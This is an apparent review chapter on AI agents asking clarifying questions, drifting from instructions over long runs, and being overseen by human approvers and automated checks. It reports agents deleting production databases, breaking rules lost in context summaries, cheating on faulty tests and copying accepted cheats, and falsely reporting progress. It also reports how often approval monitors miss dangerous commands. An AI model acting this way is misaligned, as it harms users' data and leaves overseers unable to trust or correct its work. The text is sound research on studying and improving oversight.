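The agents in that experiment had instructions to clarify important details. Without such instructions, many agents hardly ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 reports of software problems, which a model had shortened, mostly by removing code and error messages. Unless the prompt encouraged questions, the models almost never asked any, even when a great deal was missing.

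Encouraging the models to ask questions helped some of them. The researchers gave each model either a full or a shortened report and told it that it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full reports. But the same prompt made Llama 3.1 70B ask questions for more than 90% of both kinds of report. Urging an agent to ask more can therefore produce more questions without making it better at judging when they are needed.

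Models are more likely to ask about some kinds of missing detail than others. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied programming puzzles with ambiguities such as "Output the square of A + B", which can mean (A + B)² or A² + B. It deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 puzzles and recorded whether models asked about them. Of the five models tested without extended reasoning, three asked about every missing rule for numerical precision and two-thirds of the missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, and three of the five never asked about the order in which things should happen.

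Some of these categories may contain only a few cases, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. A number without a unit looks incomplete, but a request to rank items reads well even if it has no rule for ties. The tea company's missing factory was similarly hard to notice.

Models also tended to stop after finding one gap. The best result on puzzles with a single gap was 30%, but no model found both gaps in more than 8% of puzzles with two. An agent that asks one sensible question may therefore have missed other gaps.

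Other gaps appear only once the work is under way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Missing facts made up 42% of the gaps, ambiguities 36% and contradictions 22%. One query, for instance, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the planted gaps.

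Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. The drop is so steep partly because every task was designed to fail if even one gap remained.

The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks, mostly because it didn't notice them. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better detection of gaps would not be enough to fix this.

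When Opus 4.6 could read only the request and not the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. An agent that reads only the request, however carefully, will therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could alternate between asking questions and coding. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused new answers with earlier assumptions already built into the code. This is compatible with the earlier findings if the agent explores first, then asks, and only then builds. Claude Sonnet 4 roughly followed this order in experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. It examined the code, asked around four questions, and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did from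 six questions asked straight away.

### Do good coders ask good questions?

Results from older models give little reason to think that models better at a task also ask better questions. With complete requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 48.8% of the puzzles that Fang and colleagues used, and GPT-4o solved 35.0%. But GPT-4o scored 0.22 for its questions and Sonnet 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards asking the right questions early. Sonnet's score stayed at 0.12 when it was allowed to reason for longer before answering. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at ordinary coding tasks, but it never asked a question when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the choice to it.

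The two abilities seem more closely linked in the newer models that worked on the Upwork tasks. The three models with the highest pass rates also got the client to fully disclose the most requirements, between 247 and 261 each, while the model with the lowest pass rate got 172. The link may be closer partly because these models were told to clarify, so they didn't have to decide whether to ask.

Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model's questions improved, and it solved more tasks. A version trained only on database queries also got better at asking about software, and vice versa. Ordinary training that rewards only finished work gives an agent no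 such reason to ask, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as getting the correct answer from the person.

### A person who doesn't know yet

A question is of little use if the person has no answer. If the agent asks the tea company's owner, before she has seen any prices, how much extra she would pay for an independent supplier, she might name a figure she later regrets, so q is high and the question saves little.

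On average, the clients behind the Upwork tasks revealed 69% of their additional requirements in the first quarter of the conversation. Some of the rest may have come later because the client had seen a draft.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive their requirements gradually. In 75 programming tasks, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and then added requirements or corrections, usually one at a time. The researchers modelled this user on experienced developers who send short, direct messages and correct details as they go. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full description at the start and 26.7% when it worked with this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

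When a model examined the failed runs, about a third of the problems it identified were technical mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Only 14% were misunderstandings or bad assumptions.

This is still an imperfect test of people who don't know what they want, because the simulated user had the full requirements from the start and held some back, whereas the owner would form her preferences as she went. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real behaviour by building 109 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. It scored how much correction each agent needed, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a hint as 0.2. Stronger agents needed less correction. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs with a score of 1.38 per run, and MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with a score of 2.17.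 But the researchers chose sessions with clear goals and checkable results, and they acknowledge that few of their tasks are open-ended.

The best agent may also depend on how a person works. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions with five models and found that the top-ranked model depended on how users specified and developed their intents. When 16 users replayed their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the models. Someone who works out what she wants by correcting drafts might therefore do badly with an agent that excels when given a complete specification.

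For such a person, the agent should replace the abstract question with a quick, concrete example. It could show the owner one supplier at 37 cents that shares a mill with her present factory and one at 40 cents that doesn't, and ask which she prefers. Choosing takes her a minute, and since the agent hasn't built anything on either option, little work is lost if she changes her mind.

### A person who answers carelessly

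Suppose the owner reads the agent's messages between meetings and answers 15% of them wrongly. Asking her still helps when the agent would be wrong more often on its own, as when a request fits three files equally well and a random pick would be wrong two times out of three. But if the agent would be wrong only 5% of the time and follows whatever answer she gives, asking raises the error rate from 5% to 15%.

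The off-switch game seems to imply that the agent should then stop consulting her, as the car should ignore the toddler. This is risky advice for an agent that overestimates its own accuracy. It also assumes she is equally careless about everything, when she may ignore file formats but think hard about her Christmas shipments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, which is plausible for someone who is paying attention but less so for someone worn down by constant requests for permission.

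A respondent with all the facts can still give wrong answers. In the Upwork experiment, the simulated client had the complete requirements, but the supervising model sent back 561 of its 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of those (7% of all replies) were wrong. The revisions corrected about 258 of the wrong replies and introduced errors into about 16 that had been right.

A real owner has no supervisor checking her replies, so the agent should treat an answer as strong evidence and compare it with what it already knows. If she says any factory will do, the agent can point out that her brief rules out the one on the invoice and ask whether she has changed her mind. A second question is worth the interruption when the conflict is about something important.

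The agent can also word its question so that a careless answer does little harm. If it writes "I'll leave out factories that share a mill with your current one, unless you want them included" and she replies "fine" without reading it, she may miss a cheaper supplier. If it asks "Is a shared mill all right?" and gets the same reply, she could lose the protection she wanted.

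## How a clear intent gets lost during a long run

Suppose the tea company's owner has settled the question of the shared mill, and her brief now covers everything that matters to her. The agent understands the brief and begins well. Over the next few hours it reads hundreds of web pages, fills in a spreadsheet and hands part of the search to other agents, and it can still come back with something she didn't want.

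*Drift* occurs when an agent's work moves away from the intent during a run without anyone deciding to change it. A better brief only partly protects against drift, because the agent can lose even instructions that were clear at the start.

### One result, four explanations

The brief tells the agent to choose the most dependable of the qualifying firms, even if it isn't the cheapest. The agent recommends the cheapest. Any of these stories would fit:

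- *A justified change of plan.* Halfway through, the agent reported that none of the firms publishes its delivery record, and the owner agreed to let price decide.
- *A misreading.* From the start, the agent took "dependable" to mean a price that stays the same, and the cheapest firm guarantees its price for two years.
- *Drift.* The agent compared delivery records for three hours, then lost the rule and ranked the remaining firms by price.
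- *Disobedience.* The agent knew that the rule applied and ignored it, because delivery records were taking too long to find.

The recommendation is the same in each case, so the owner needs the trace to find the cause. If it contains a message in which she approved the change, that explains it. If not, she can check whether the agent ever looked at delivery records. If it never did, it probably misread her. If it stopped partway, she needs to know whether it still had the rule at that point. The agent's written reasoning may help, though it doesn't always reflect why the agent acted. A stronger test is to rerun the work from just before the switch with the rule restated. If the agent goes back to delivery records, it had probably lost the rule.

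Evaluators have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents spend hours building browser games, uses a sensible working rule. It compares the work with the current goal, including any approved changes, as well as with the first plan. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but its work served the goal throughout.

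### Do agents forget the goal?

In the simplest theory of long runs, small chances of error compound with every step, as they do with open choices. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats this as a useful baseline that real runs don't follow. One example is Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. The collapses showed no clear link to how full the model's working memory was.

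*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an early direct test of drift. An agent managed a share portfolio for 30 simulated quarters with a single goal, such as maximizing profit. News articles and emails from colleagues argued for a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never ordered a change. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without pressure. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal reduced the drift significantly. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but all four drifted to some degree.

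Those models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models through the same 30 steps and found practically no drift except in GPT-4o-mini, which they had included for comparison. The game-building agents also stayed on task, with goal retention, a measure of whether each operation still served the task, between 96% and 100% over runs of around a thousand model calls. When these agents went wrong, they tended to leave the plan or break a rule about how to work.

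Today's agents therefore seldom forget their goal, at least when it is as concrete as making a game or a profit. The tea company's agent will probably still be looking for boxes after six hours, but it may have forgotten that it mustn't write to the manufacturers.

### Rules that drop out of the summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long run nears the limit, the software around the model asks for a summary of the work so far, discards the older history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Most popular agents condense their history this way, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and the coding agent Codex warns users that doing it repeatedly can make the model less accurate.

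In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. A scripted message then told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 summaries had kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary omitted that instruction and in 8% of those where the summary kept it.

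That agent ran on a fairly small open model, but stronger models lose rules as well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summarizing prompt requested constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.7 of the three rules on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.5.

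Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, with 269 user instructions in total. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can open its files to see what it is building, while a prohibition exists only in the conversation. The tea company's agent could work out its next step from a half-finished table of suppliers, but the table wouldn't include the instruction not to contact them.

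In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) edited the summaries of agents' histories to test whether agents break a rule because the summary omits it or because the run is long and confusing. The model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule it could still see in a long, uncondensed history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Across seven models, condensing the history raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%.

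Violations of house rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general norms against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a live database, rose by 6 points. Most of the prohibitions in a private brief are house rules.

Summarizing an agent's history doesn't explain every lapse. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents that cheated had started doing so before the first summary. Keeping the whole history doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there.

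### Pressure to finish

An agent can also see a rule and still give it too little weight. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent had to email quarterly updates. The agent was allowed to email only existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In one version of the firm's 415 records, only 14 people qualified. A manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages about the low number of recipients, but none of them lifted a restriction.

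With the three conditions written into its instructions, the agent contacted people outside them in 4 of 15 runs. When its instructions covered only its role in helping with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. The clearer specification accounts for much of that difference, but it didn't prevent every breach. In all 15 of the clearly specified runs, the agent also searched for people who didn't meet the conditions, even if it didn't then contact them, so checking only the sent emails would have missed most of the drift from the conditions.

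This mechanism is the closest to disobedience, because the agent still has the rule. In many passages the agent argued against widening the list, so the evidence doesn't show that its occasional breaches were deliberate. The study covers one fictional firm and mainly one model, DeepSeek's chat model.

Working conditions can put an agent under pressure even when no one is rushing it. In the preliminary tests of *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents meet fewer of the user's explicit requirements, though the itineraries they produced still looked feasible.

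Several agents can break a limit together even if each stays within its own. In one scenario from *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' agent systems, agents could each approve payments of up to $20 to customers, with a shared cap of $40 a quarter. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those they did so through individually permitted payments. Stronger pressure to meet targets raised the share of runs with such joint violations from 70% to 87%, but the service met its target 7.3% of the time either way.

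### When the measure replaces the aim

An agent may start to work toward whatever is counted, as a teacher paid by pupils' test scores might. If the tea company's agent learns that its shortlist is complete once it has five names, it may check the fifth name less carefully than the first.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that adding one sentence to a task can lead agents to break explicit instructions. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, typically by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible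 tests, but left the aim and the ban unchanged, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Among agents in teams who saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work, 4 of 68 cheated.

When an agent breaks a rule to reach a result, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether it was obeying an order or pursuing a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) therefore gives each task in two versions, one that demands a particular result and one that only gives the agent an incentive to reach it. An agent that falsifies data only in the first version may be following orders too literally, while one that also does so in the second has chosen the shortcut itself.

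A measurable goal does not always corrupt an agent's work. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents told to maximize net income showed no misconduct, and none even messaged its direct rival.

### Errors at the hand-over

When several agents share a job, each works from what the others pass on. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 10 of them, this error was in how the agents had communicated or divided the work at the outset. Across all the failed runs, this error typically occurred 18% of the way through.

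In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one published run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The study doesn't measure how often such errors occur, because it includes only failures, and an AI model annotated them. Still, the pattern suggests that a system can contain all the information it needs and fail because no agent is assigned to compare that information with the brief. If the tea company's research agent notes that a firm is a trader but the agent writing the recommendation receives only names and prices, the person who would understand the warning never sees it.

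Passing on the full history can lead the next model to continue earlier drift. Menon and colleagues let newer models take over runs in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several models that had resisted all pressure in their own runs continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the original goal. In a variant where the goal changed during the run, most models recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares that no longer fitted it. They did worse when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16.

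### Cheating that spreads

Agents also copy one another's habits. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions recorded in advance. They used six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. In many of the experiments, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted, often labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

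In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

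Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably partly right. One is that an "accepted" label works as permission, which a rejection takes away. The other is that the record shows a working method for passing an otherwise impossible test, and the method remains there after a rejection. Deleting rejected work from the record might therefore help more than only marking it as rejected, though Vaid hasn't tested that.

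Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or to 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

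The habit didn't always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A short written hand-over seems to drop bad habits, just as a summary drops rules. It would be reasonable to give a new agent the original brief word for word and only notes on everything else.

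These results come from one kind of programming task, and most of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rest of its model family may not behave this way, since another study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

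### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. This is apparently the case that Ji and colleagues cite. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment. When it found mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem itself instead of stopping or asking for help, according to Techlomedia's *AI Deletes Production Database* (2026). The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume containing the live data and recent backups. Nobody at the company had realized that the token allowed this. The company eventually got its data back, according to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, which adds that some of the details come from the agent's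 own account and should be treated with caution.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that the agent misinterpreted its task, which would make this a misreading. Techlomedia describes the agent moving from its assigned job to a repair nobody had requested, which sounds more like drift. Determining which account is right would require the full trace.

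Limits and permissions offered the best chance of preventing the deletion. A token that worked only in staging would have stopped it regardless of the agent's reasoning, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less harmful. An instruction to stop and ask whenever access fails might also have worked, if the agent had followed it. A review of the plan would probably have missed the danger, because the mismatch came up only during the work. The later stages of the steering loop did not help, since the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.

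A limit stated only in words would have been weaker protection. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a declared freeze on all changes.

### What has helped, and what hasn't

The best-tested remedies deal with rules that get lost in condensing.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it | Source |
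|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the rule in the first message after the summary | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% | Wang and colleagues |
| Keeping a separate list of the user's rules and adding it to every summary | Answers that followed the rule | 54% | 93–96% | Wang and colleagues |
| Exempting the rule from condensing and reinserting it word for word | Forbidden actions | 30% | 0% | Chen |

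Repeating a rule is the least reliable of these, partly because somebody has to remember to do it. With the separate list, a small model does this automatically by reading each message from the user and recording any lasting rule it finds. The main test may overstate the list's benefit, since it offered two possible answers and 54% is close to guessing. Exempting the rule adds very little text, and it didn't make agents overcautious, because they still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. But this works only for rules that the software can quote, so it can't preserve a preference that the owner has only hinted at.

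Saving more of the history has been less useful. Salle and colleagues wrote the entire history to a file that the agent could reopen after each summary. This didn't improve any model's task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't test whether the file helped agents follow their rules.

The evidence on shorter runs is mixed. In one set of conversations, summaries of 10,000 tokens kept up to about 90% of the rules, far more than summaries of 100,000. But summarizing earlier means summarizing more often, and in Chen's tests the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four successive summaries. Splitting a job into separate runs, each starting from the full brief, should avoid this problem, but none of these experiments tested it directly. Shortening a task also doesn't help an agent that lacks the ability to do it. *CEO-Bench*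 (2026) cut its simulated business from 500 days to 50, and every model still finished with less cash than it started with.

Controls outside the agent don't depend on its memory. Voroshilov tried four with the asset manager's agent: a purpose statement repeated at every turn, a search tool that returned only permitted contacts, a log comparing authorized with actual scope, and a check before each action. Together they prevented all unlawful contact while letting the agent finish its task, and each also worked alone. But with 15 runs per condition, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%.

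A separate check helps only if the errors it finds are then corrected. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat but left it where other agents could learn from it. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, an agent or tool flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but the response never removed the error. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan or the agent's general approach, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

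## What people catch when they approve plans and actions

Many agent products require a person's approval before work continues. Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval of individual commands. The coding agent Devin instead stops for approval twice, once for its plan and once for its finished code. What the person can catch depends on what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command.

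To approve an action, a person needs to know what it will change, whether she can undo it and whether the job calls for it. Approval prompts often leave this out. In 31 of the 290 user reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, "Run python3 setup.py?" looks routine even though the script could do almost anything.

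To approve a *plan*, she needs to know the purpose well enough to notice what is missing, such as a step to find out who makes the tea company's boxes.

To accept a finished *result*, an overseer needs a way to tell a right answer from one that only looks right, which usually means knowing how the agent reached it. The knowledge and observation that Passi and Singh require of an overseer therefore differ with each kind of approval, so a person can be good at one and poor at another.

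### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approving actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

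The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it happens, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Adding human review to the software check would have stopped few additional commands. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, while the check blocked 800 that testers approved. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check also caught most of the commands that testers blocked.

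The decline over a session fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only a small part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

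Usage data show a similar pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

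### How far the comparison holds

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. A developer who could destroy her employer's database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study in the announcement that made the automated check the default for most subscribers. The test favored the check, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A check that blocked everything would have caught 100%, so the catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, nearly all of which were presumably harmless.

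However, the same article reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. According to the article, the check is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, which the August announcement still recommends.

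These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they are probably not enough to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points for commands of this kind. Data from real use also provides some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

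The 97% approval rate doesn't show how well people catch dangerous actions. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 990. Someone who approves 970 may have stopped all ten dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones, or she may have rejected 30 at random and probably missed all ten. Similarly, a user may reject a plan because it contains a mistake or because she has thought of something she would like better. Still, the contrast with the 39% suggests that people engage more with plans, which are about matters they have opinions on.

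### Safe and beside the point

Harmless steps can still add up to a recommendation that the tea company's owner doesn't want, and an automated check for danger should let them all through. The owner knows why she wants a second supplier, which is information the check lacks, but each approval prompt shows her only one step. Anthropic's experiment contained only dangerous commands, so it didn't test whether people or software would notice this kind of failure sooner.

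In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks.

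That is far better than 13.6%, but the task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain words, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a second look. A developer who answers hundreds of prompts about shell commands has none of these advantages.

Participants approved some actions far more often than others. Of the 34 in this group, 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, 11 approved the lounge pass, and 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. They apparently looked for harm or expense and paid less attention to whether anyone had asked for the action. But many may simply have welcomed the call, which Yan counts as overreach because it was outside the assigned task.

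Another group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which nearly halved the number of prompts. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, which people should have blocked by the study's standard, but the group blocked 53.9% of them.

### A result that passes its tests

People who accept finished work have more information to judge it by, but they often check it and still miss what is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

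Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. They went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 cases, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't see what it meant.

In one task involving a member's bill, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might never reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, the participant has to ask how the code could be wrong.

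Participants' confidence was no guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it survived, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, and 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. That comparison rests on very few people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, it supports Passi and Singh's warning that people stop checking a reliable agent.

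### The ironies of automation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" over time. Agents produce more than people can follow, so people start approving work based on impressions. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they also lose track of its current state and eventually get out of practice. They are then poorly prepared to step in when an agent fails in an unusual way.

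Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If a company trains its agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Users would then approve more of the agents' work while checking it less carefully.

The core of the argument dates to "Ironies of Automation" (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what remains for people to do once machines run a process. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes her answer, people keep the tasks that are hardest to automate, lose the skills for those tasks through disuse, and have to monitor the machines, which they do badly. The operators of her day had once run the process by hand and were "riding on their skills", according to a passage quoted in *The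 Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), but she did not expect their successors to have such skills.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to keep up. But the experiment with silent defects gives the objection some support. After participants saw how their first three programs had done, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better aimed, not more frequent. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the study, and people who use agents at work seldom get a list of the errors they missed.

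Better displays are another popular proposal, but the results so far are disappointing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

Mitchell and colleagues would rather have organizations measure and protect oversight. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating reviewers, and not letting anyone who benefits from an approval grant it. The last suggestion is hard for a small firm like the tea company, whose owner wants the boxes and is the only person available to question the recommendation.

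### Do people lose the skill?

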